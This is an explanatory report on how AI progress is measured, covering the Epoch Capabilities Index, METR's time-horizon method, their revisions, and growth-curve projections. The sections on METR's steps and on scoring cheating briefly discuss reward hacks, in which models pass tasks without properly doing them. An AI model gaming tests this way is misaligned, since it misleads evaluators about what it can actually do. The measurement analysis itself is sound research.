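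The link depends entirely on the middle model. If it had scored 20% on the new test instead of 12%, the new test's difficulty and the late model's ability would both be estimated at about 164, six points lower. The example also had to assume the slopes. Estimating the new test's slope would require at least two models with scores on both tests, preferably scores that are far apart.

Real data have many more links but also many gaps. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings, and left out any model with fewer than four scores. The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes give little information about ability.

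In the same list, Epoch AI enters the old and corrected FrontierMath problem sets as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope, so 50% on one need not mean the same as 50% on the other. The list also still includes SWE-bench Verified. If its faulty tests hold good models below 100%, some of those lost points will count in the curve as a lack of ability.

### Where the numbers on the scale come from

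Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The data therefore don't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so researchers have to choose both. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's estimated ability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65.

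The ECI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful on this scale, so GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigns the 150 to GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, but a later Epoch AI table assigns it to the high setting.

### How fast the index has risen

Ho and colleagues found that the best ability score rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The 0.84 units between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 equal 20 ECI points, so this rate is about 13 ECI points a year. The fit uses no release dates, so it doesn't force newer models to score higher.

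When the trend line is allowed one change in slope, the change falls in April 2024, with a rise of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives these rates as about 8 and 15 ECI points a year, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes the change as a 90% acceleration.

That test is fairly weak on its own. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. The ratio in the real data, 1.95, was also just below their chosen threshold of 2.

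Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes a better case. It fits eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checks how well each predicts later results. On three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best fit was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. In a later update, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models had gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

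This may also explain why the bend comes in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. If ability jumped in September, a single line that can bend but not jump has to steepen earlier to reach the later scores. The April date is a result of how the line was fitted, so it would be a mistake to look for an event that month to explain it.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a set-up that developers have not focused on in training. The measure also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in pace. Still, the three measures that showed acceleration draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and progress in other areas may have been steadier.

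Two features of the index could exaggerate the change. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list came out in April 2024 or later. If these newer tests favour the kind of reasoning that developers were then training for, the newest models' lead will look larger than it would on a fixed set of tests. The size of each gap also depends on the use of a logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve could keep the models in much the same order but stretch some gaps and shrink others, which matters a great deal for judging whether the trend line has bent.

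### When old scores change

Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, so a model's score can change even if nobody tests it again, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains. The table below compares an edition covering models up to December 2025 with one from 2026.

| Model | Earlier ECI | Later ECI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | +1.3 |
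| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 150.0 | less than 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.5 | 143.0 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 | +0.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 | 96.0 | +4.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro went from two points ahead of GPT-5.2 to slightly behind it. The first ranking was uncertain because the earlier intervals overlapped, running from 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 149.0 to 157.0 for GPT-5.2. LLaMA-7B's score changed most, which is unsurprising for a model so far below both anchors.

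These shifts hardly affect a trend over several years, but they can distort a comparison over a few months. In the later edition, the best score rose by 3.2 points between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year. Taking Gemini's score from the earlier edition instead gives a rise of 2.2 points, or about 10 a year. Anyone calculating a growth rate should take every score from the same edition and record which edition they used.

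The method can also change. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a switch to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026. The new version gives a range of plausible values for each model's ability, and the published score is the average of that range. The two anchor models have no range, so every other model's range describes its position relative to them.

### Linking one version of a test to the next

Many trends track one test through its revisions instead of combining dozens of tests. The link between versions then depends on the models tested on both. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined this link for the two suites of mostly software tasks that METR used before and after its January 2026 revision. Seven models had a time horizon on both suites.

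Costa plotted the new horizons against the old ones on a logarithmic scale and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would mean that the revision multiplied every horizon by the same amount, leaving the doubling time unchanged. The estimated slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling on the old suite becomes a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Horizons that doubled every 120 days on the old suite would double about every 100 days on the new one, even though the models are the same.

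The study has too few shared models to make 1.206 a reliable correction factor. A study with seven models has an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take 31. The fit also treats the old horizons as exact, although METR's intervals are wide. One slope describes the revision only loosely. In METR's January figures, GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of an early GPT-4 on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones, but Claude Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 shrank on the new tasks.

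The choice of scale can affect the result more than the number of models does. Costa also compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.976 on the logit scale, which the ECI also uses, but 1.312 with raw percentages and 1.984 with their logarithms. The logit slope is close to 1, but its interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and requires harder reasoning, so it isn't just a new edition of the same exam.

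Costa recommends that whoever revises a test should choose a panel of models from across the old score range and run them all on both versions. It is better to do this when the new version comes out than to reconstruct the link between the two versions later, because old models disappear from sale.

The audit behind these figures covers 62 AI systems and evidence up to 12 August 2026. Of its 71 quantitative results, 52 (73%) came from METR's newer suite. These 52 results are not independent of each other, because they share tasks and methods, and an error in either could affect all of them.

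The 73% applies only to Costa's own record, though, and is weak evidence about the field as a whole. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Costa calls the record "an audit sample, not a census". The sample also appears to count each METR system twice, since it has horizons for 26 systems at two success rates, which makes exactly 52. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 58%.

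### Does the index measure general ability?

A common objection to the ECI is that it measures how well models do on benchmarks, which may differ from how capable they are. Developers can train for well-known tests, and Epoch AI accepts that this could lead the index to overestimate some models. Ho and colleagues add that benchmarks are often unrealistic and that the ones they selected probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

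The usual reply is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Using a single ability number per model, Ho and colleagues accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. If developers were only training models for one test after another, a high score on one would be little help in predicting the score on the next.

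They also used that number to predict METR's time horizons, fitting the relationship on about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. The number explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified alone were worse than guessing the average.

These correlations are evidence that the index measures more than a collection of unrelated tricks. But METR's suite is also a benchmark, so the agreement doesn't show that the ability carries over to ordinary work. Newer models are also better at almost everything, so any two tests given to models from several years will correlate. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would be a tougher check.

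A single score also hides differences between developers' models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Anyone choosing a model for programming would learn more from programming tests than from a small difference in ECI.

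A single scale can't describe both people and AI models. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that most humans get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse. One ability score can't account for both patterns, so the paper uses four. An ECI score can therefore help compare two models, but it can't show whether either has reached human level.

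Epoch AI has also tested leading models on its own staff's work. In November 2026, it reported that none of the six models it tested met its standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI scores.

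## Measuring progress by the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures AI ability in a familiar unit, hours of skilled human work, but it can only use tasks with a known human completion time. A score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no meaning outside the index. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian point out that the ECI is harder to interpret but can combine many more benchmarks because it doesn't need human completion times.

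### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's method has five steps:

1. Choose the tasks. METR takes them from two collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and adds a set of shorter software tasks. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result. A long task has to be a single piece of work, so METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.
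2. Time people on them. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people typically attempt each task. The human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
3. Run the model. It attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and tokens. Software and human reviewers then look for reward hacks, in which a model gets a pass without doing the task properly.
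4. Fit a curve that links the model's chance of success to the human time.
5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve in step 4 is a logistic regression, with one curve for each model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. A higher α means a more capable model, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from 10 hours to 20.

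Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate q:

log₂(t) = (α − ln(q / (1 − q))) / β

At 50%, the term ln(q / (1 − q)) is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80%, the term is ln 4, or about 1.386.

The 228 tasks in the suite that METR introduced in January 2026 belong to only 79 families, because many tasks are variants of one another. METR therefore gives each task in a large family less weight, so that a family of nine tasks counts three times as much as a family of one.

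### Two horizons from one curve

On METR's first suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a curve with α = 3.314 and β = 0.4053, and the calculation from the curve back to the horizons goes like this:

- At 50%, log₂(t) = 3.314 / 0.4053 = 8.18, so t is about 289 minutes.
- At 80%, log₂(t) = (3.314 − 1.386) / 0.4053 = 4.76, so t is about 27 minutes.

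The same curve gives a success rate for every other length of task.

| Human time | Chance of success on the curve |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. Because this decline is gradual, the two horizons are far apart, and a model can still complete some tasks longer than its horizon. On this curve, Opus 4.5 would complete more than a quarter of tasks that take a person 24 hours.

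The 99% horizon on this curve would be about seven seconds. METR does not publish horizons at that level because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could determine the result.

The choice of success rate can also change which model looks best. Opus 4.5 was well ahead of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at a 50% success rate (289 minutes against 173), but The Decoder noted that at 80% Opus 4.5 was about level with older models.

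Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He is right that the threshold matters, since raising it to 80% shortened Opus 4.5's time horizon more than tenfold. But METR finds very similar growth at 50% and 80% on its tasks, so a higher threshold shortens the horizons without slowing their growth much.

Letting the model try again would only partly answer Marcus, because its attempts at a task are not independent. If they were, and each had a 50% chance, three attempts would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so retries would be unlikely to get it much past two-thirds. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's runs on a task had the same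 result, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if runs were independent. A two-hour horizon therefore mostly means that a model can do about half of two-hour tasks, rather than that it has an even chance on each one.

### How good the human times are

METR has no usable measured time for 29% of its tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. In the January 2026 suite, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. Cost is an obvious reason, because four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of skilled work.

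The measured times are also biased, because METR leaves out failed attempts. If two people finished a task in two hours and two others gave up after six, METR would record two hours, even though the task was harder than that suggests for half of the people who tried it.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how much such problems matter. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of eight hours could really be anywhere from 3.5 to 18 hours.

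The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected because overstating all the human times by the same factor overstates every model's horizon by that factor, which leaves the growth from one model to the next unchanged. An error that varies with task length is more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks. If METR did, the times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, and the horizons of recent models have grown faster than METR's figures suggest.

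The same reasoning answers part of Witkin's criticism in *Against the METR graph*. He argues that METR timed the tasks using a very small and biased sample of its own peers, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace much knowledge work. The people METR hired are certainly not typical, since most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. But using an unusual group mainly affects the estimated length of the tasks AI can complete, and has much less effect on how fast that length grows. Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic, which is harder to answer because correcting the human times wouldn't make the tasks more realistic.

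### How METR's estimates have changed

METR has revised the measure several times since it introduced it.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | First suite | Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 |
| January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170 | Doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 |
| March 2026 | Correction of a statistical mistake | Horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% |
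| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview added, with a warning | METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable |
| November 2026 | Much longer and more open-ended tasks added | Horizons beyond the old ceiling |

In January, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. This raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for the best models more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

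The revision shows faster growth since 2023 because it lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the revised suite measures something slightly different. The intervals for the two doubling times overlap widely (129 to 211 days on the old suite, 107 to 161 on the new one). METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, because some were no longer available and others had been far from the frontier. The January revision is therefore weak evidence that AI progress was faster than METR had thought.

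The March mistake was in the regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Too strong a penalty can make the curve too flat. For a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve crosses 50% success at a longer task length, which inflates the horizon. The correction lowered METR's February figure for Claude Opus 4.6 by 17%, from 14 hours 30 minutes to about 12 hours.

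Corrections of this kind cannot help when the tasks are too easy for a model. METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes to place the 50% point. Timothy B. Lee describes how Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little to limit how high the estimate could go. He also reports that METR's David Rein has stressed how noisy such results are. The figure of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is best read as a lower bound, because the model may have been well above it and the suite had too few hard tasks to show this.

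The treatment of cheating can also move a horizon a long way. Take an invented model that passes half of its runs on eight-hour tasks, and suppose reviewers find that a fifth of those passes were reward hacks. They can score them in three ways:

- If they count the hacks as successes, the model passes 50% of its runs and its horizon is eight hours.
- If they drop those runs, it passes 40 out of every 90, or 44%. On a curve as gentle as Opus 4.5's, the horizon falls to about five and a half hours.
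- If they count the hacks as failures, it passes 40% and the horizon falls to four hours.

The model's behaviour is the same in all three cases. A reader comparing two models needs to know that METR scored them by the same rule, especially if one cheats more often.

### The November 2026 update

The title of METR's 20 November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes capabilities as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks to the suite that are estimated to take humans much longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

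Faisal reports second-hand that the update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and a horizon of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra. These figures are roughly consistent with the earlier record. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.7 doublings, and the two models were released seven months apart, which gives about four months per doubling. The two horizons were measured on different task suites, so this comparison can't distinguish 3.6 months from four.

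Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate is not fully independent of METR's work, because converting index scores into hours relies on METR's own time horizons.

### The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount every time the time a human needs to complete it doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the formula's straight line with a curve, shared by all the systems, that could rise quickly at some task lengths and slowly at others. In a second version, they also estimated a separate difficulty for each task and allowed for similarities between tasks in the same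 family.

They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the time a task takes humans over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task in METR's suite is not much harder for AI than a five-minute one. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

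An invented example shows why horizons in this stretch are so unstable. Suppose one model succeeds on 50% of two-minute tasks and 46% of 30-minute tasks, so its horizon is two minutes. A slightly better model succeeds on 54% and 50%, so its horizon is 30 minutes. A gain of four percentage points raises the horizon 15-fold, or almost four doublings.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether their curves were better than METR's straight line by fitting the curves to some task families and predicting the results on others. They scored the predictions on 12 measures and compared them with those from a variant of METR's method in which all models share one slope. That variant did better than METR's original method on 11 of the 12 measures, and both new versions had better average scores than the variant on all 12.

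Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are in this range, but the leading models of 2026 are far above it. The reanalysis therefore changes the early part of the trend more than the recent part. It still matters for any growth rate measured from GPT-4, whose estimate is one of the least certain on the chart.

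Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each system's general ability on the suite without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than the new horizons were. So METR's chart may be a good record of how fast ability on these tasks has risen, even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

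Nguyen and Fithian are more worried about extending the method to longer tasks. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond the roughly 30 hours that the old suite covers. If it hardly rises between, say, one week and one month, a small improvement could move a model's horizon from one to the other, while if it rises steeply, a large improvement could barely change the horizon. They propose plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, which would reveal either problem. The much longer tasks in METR's November suite need this check.

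In some kinds of work, the time a task takes people is also a poor guide to whether AI can do it. METR found only a weak link between the two when it tried its method on video understanding, and a later study by other researchers found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such fields, a model could have a long horizon and still fail many short tasks.

### Comparing horizons with work inside AI companies

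METR's human times are for people new to the project, and its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs. It has never claimed that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do a day of any professional's work. Witkin quotes differences between the tasks and real work that METR's original paper lists, including automatic scoring, no other agents to work with or compete against, and few tasks with tight resources or serious consequences for mistakes. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of by an automatic test. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

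A gap between METR's time horizons and ordinary work is unsurprising. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates this gap at a factor of 41 for Google and 33 for OpenAI, at an 80% success rate.

Those multiples depend on how Naam built both sides of the comparison. His benchmark horizons are estimates from ECI scores rather than measurements, and they rely on a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. The companies' internal horizons are nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, so multiples of 41 and 33 imply benchmark horizons of about six hours and nearly nine. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured by May was 3.1 hours, for Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. With that figure, the multiples would fall to 21 and 12. These lower multiples understate the gap, since newer models than Mythos probably have longer horizons,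 but they show that much of it depends on a conversion rule that nobody has checked against measured horizons as long as the ones it predicts.

However, Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools the models use. The adjustment is reasonable because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If 15% of requests are impossible for anyone, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even a very capable model might manage that only on very short tasks.

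Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. The success rates OpenAI published for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours allow a rough check. The table below applies METR's formula to the two rates for each month (23% and 13% in March, 46% and 35% in October), using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the task length.

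| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At a 50% success rate, the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every five months, close to the roughly four months on METR's tasks. At 80%, it hardly changed. Naam's claim of slow growth therefore holds at 80%, the success rate he chose, but not at 50%.

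The 80% row is the weaker of the two because it extends a line through two points to tasks far shorter than either. Its figure of 16 minutes matches Naam's adjusted one, but he used a different method, so the match could be a coincidence.

If the pattern is real, and not a result of staff assigning different tasks, it is a problem for the common use of METR's chart, because METR's 50% and 80% trends are so similar. At OpenAI, models would be getting much better at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones. The failures could occur because the models make careless mistakes, or because people give unclear instructions and tools break. Better models would fix the careless mistakes but might do little about unclear instructions and broken tools. OpenAI could distinguish these causes by having people attempt a sample of the short tasks that its agents failed.

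## Choosing a growth curve and projecting it

METR's January 2026 data support a forecast of 19, 37 or 93 hours for the best time horizon a year after Claude Opus 4.5, depending only on which years go into the trend. Anyone who projects AI capability has to make five choices, and each can change the answer:

1. Which models count. The trend can include every model tested or only those that set a record.
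2. The fitting window, which is the period of past data the trend uses.
3. The curve. It can be exponential, a straight line, or an S-shape that levels off.
4. The driver. Capability can depend on calendar time or on inputs such as computing power.
5. How to carry uncertainty forward, both in the starting point and in the rate of growth.

### Which models count

METR and Epoch AI usually fit their trends to models that scored higher than every earlier release. This keeps small, cheap models from lowering a trend line meant to describe the frontier, but it also favours lucky results. When measurements are noisy, a model that sets a record is more likely than others to have scored above its true ability. This luck raises the whole line without changing its slope if the noise stays the same size over time, but if the noise grows, it raises the latest points most and makes growth look faster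 than it is.

Time horizon estimates have become noisier. After METR published a very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6, Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in the previous months was real or a statistical artifact.

The usual method also gives more weight to a year with many small releases than to a year with two big ones. When Epoch AI tested for acceleration, it therefore selected the data in four ways: record-setting models, the main numbered releases from three large developers, the best score available on each day, and the same daily series with straight lines drawn between records. The fourth way keeps frequent releases from looking like fast progress. Epoch AI's main conclusions held under all four.

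A trend that combines several developers can accelerate even when none of them speeds up. Suppose company A's best model scores 140 and gains 12 points a year, and company B's scores 134 and gains 18. B catches up after one year, so the best score rises by 12 points in the first year and 18 in the second. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes a similar effect in the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. This revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased.

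### One projection, three windows

A projection with a constant doubling time needs only one formula:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(days ahead / doubling time)

Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 130.8 days, it doubles 2.79 times in a year, which multiplies it by 6.9 to 2,214 minutes, or 37 hours. The table applies the same calculation to the three doubling times that METR published in January 2026.

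| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 1,612 hours |

The fastest projection is five times the slowest after one year and 23 times after two.

A long window averages over periods when companies trained models in very different ways. METR's long window also mixes two task suites, because METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new one. A short window describes current methods better but includes few models, so one unusual result can change the fitted slope. METR gives a 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 (107 to 161 days) but none for the doubling time since 2024. A steep recent stretch is easy to find in almost any noisy series, so a forecaster should choose the window before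 looking at the slopes, or report results for several windows.

The table also treats the starting point as exact, although the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. With the middle doubling time, that interval alone gives a range of 20 to 84 hours after one year. The uncertainty in the doubling time alone gives 26 to 57 hours. Combining the two errors as if they were independent gives about 18 to 93 hours, almost the same as the spread between the three windows. The true range is probably wider, even if growth stays exponential, because Opus 4.5 is the last point in the data, and an overestimate of its horizon would raise both the starting point and the slope.

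### Checking the projection against 2026

The best figure for comparison comes from a second-hand report that METR's November 2026 update puts GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, or 40 hours. This is close to the middle projection of 37 hours, but that projection is not for Astra's release date, and METR's trends use release dates. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, 283 days after Opus 4.5. For that date, the three doubling times give 14, 24 and 49 hours. The reported horizon lies between the two faster projections and implies a doubling time of about 97 days.

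The tasks also changed between the two measurements. In January, a new task suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, though the model was the same. If the November tasks inflated Astra's horizon by as much, a comparable figure would be 26 hours, close to the middle projection for September.

The March correction affects the comparison in the other direction. If it cut Opus 4.5's horizon by 20%, the largest reduction in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the starting point would be 256 minutes, and every projection in the table would also fall by 20%. The growth from Opus 4.5 to Astra would then imply a doubling time of 88 days instead of 97.

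By early May 2026, METR had estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. A doubling time of 196.5 days would have put the horizon at 9.5 hours by then, so the result counts against that figure. This one result is too uncertain to show whether the right doubling time was 89 days or 131.

### Exponential and S-shaped curves

A quantity grows exponentially if it keeps multiplying by the same factor in each period. Many technologies instead follow an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. The usual formula for one is the logistic curve:

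h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k sets the speed, and t₀ is the turning point, where the curve has reached half its ceiling and stops getting steeper. Long before the turning point, the S-curve is almost the same as an exponential. The example below starts both curves at 1, with the exponential doubling every year and the S-curve approaching a ceiling of 1,024.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
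|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 205 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 819 |

In year 8, the S-curve is two years from its turning point and only a fifth below the exponential. Measurements as uncertain as METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 could not distinguish the two curves. Early data also provide almost no information about the ceiling. Raising the ceiling from 1,024 to 10,000 would raise the S-curve's year 5 value only from 31.1 to 31.9.

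### Had growth already turned in 2025?

METR's original paper considered an S-curve and reported a turning point far in the future. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani disputed this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that the turning point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their curve also fitted the data better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27.37 compared with 339.93, or typical misses of about 5 minutes compared with 18.

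That comparison favours the S-curve because it measures errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to minimise those errors, while METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon by 20 minutes adds 400 to the total of squared errors. Estimating GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon at a tenth of its value adds only 24, though the error is much larger in proportion, so an S-curve fitted this way mostly describes the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to.

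They don't state the S-curve's ceiling, but it can be estimated from the turning point, 6 June. On the suite they used, the record-setters on either side of that date were o3 (94 minutes, April) and Grok 4 (109 minutes, July). A curve that fits these models well would pass through about 100 minutes in June. Its ceiling is twice its value at the turning point, so it would be around 200 minutes.

Growth did not level off at 200 minutes, the ceiling of the simple S-curve. Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in their data and had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite, though its interval was wide enough to include 200. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and even the lower end of its interval, five hours, was above the ceiling. The 40 hours reported in November is 12 times the ceiling, far too large a difference for the change of tasks to explain.

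### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, in which AI capability comes from two technologies. One is the base language model, and the other is the reasoning that developers have trained models to do since o1-preview in September 2024. In simplified form:

horizon = scale × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow an S-curve, and reasoning counts as zero for models without it. Because the two parts multiply, rapid growth in reasoning can keep the total rising after the base levels off. Ge and colleagues proved more generally that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points grows roughly exponentially at first, grows more slowly as one technology after another matures, and levels off after the last turning point.

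The fitted model put the turning point for the base at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. It stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. The height of the plateau has to be inferred. The 196-day doubling trend rises from 173 minutes in November 2025 to a little over six hours in July 2026, and reasoning can at most double the horizon after its turning point, so the plateau would be around 13 hours if the base had nearly stopped growing.

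Astra's reported 40 hours is also well above this, but the comparison is a weaker test than the one for the simple curve because the suites differ and the plateau is only a rough estimate.

Ge and colleagues wrote that they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not "to establish a rigorous forecast" of their own, so it would be unfair to judge their work as a failed forecast. They correctly said that data alone can't rule out either continued growth or a plateau. They also made a stronger claim, that growth "is not exponential" but "plateauing or possibly linear", which the 2026 results contradict.

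The disagreement was mostly about whether developers will keep finding new technologies. Every technology has a limit, but exponential growth can continue if they find another improvement as large as reasoning before the gains from the last one run out. A fit to past horizons can't show whether they will, so choosing between an exponential and a single S-curve means assuming either that further improvements of that size will come or that they won't.

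### Projecting through computing power

Extrapolating a trend over time assumes that whatever drove past growth will keep growing at the same pace. Projecting from training compute removes that assumption for one important input. Suppose developers quadruple their training compute each year and the best ability score rises by 12 points a year, or six points per doubling of compute. If compute only doubles next year, the trend over time still gives a gain of 12 points, but the trend based on compute gives six.

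The true gain would probably lie between them. Some of the past 12 points came from better algorithms and data, which would keep improving while compute growth slowed. A simple compute trend counts those points as gains from compute too.

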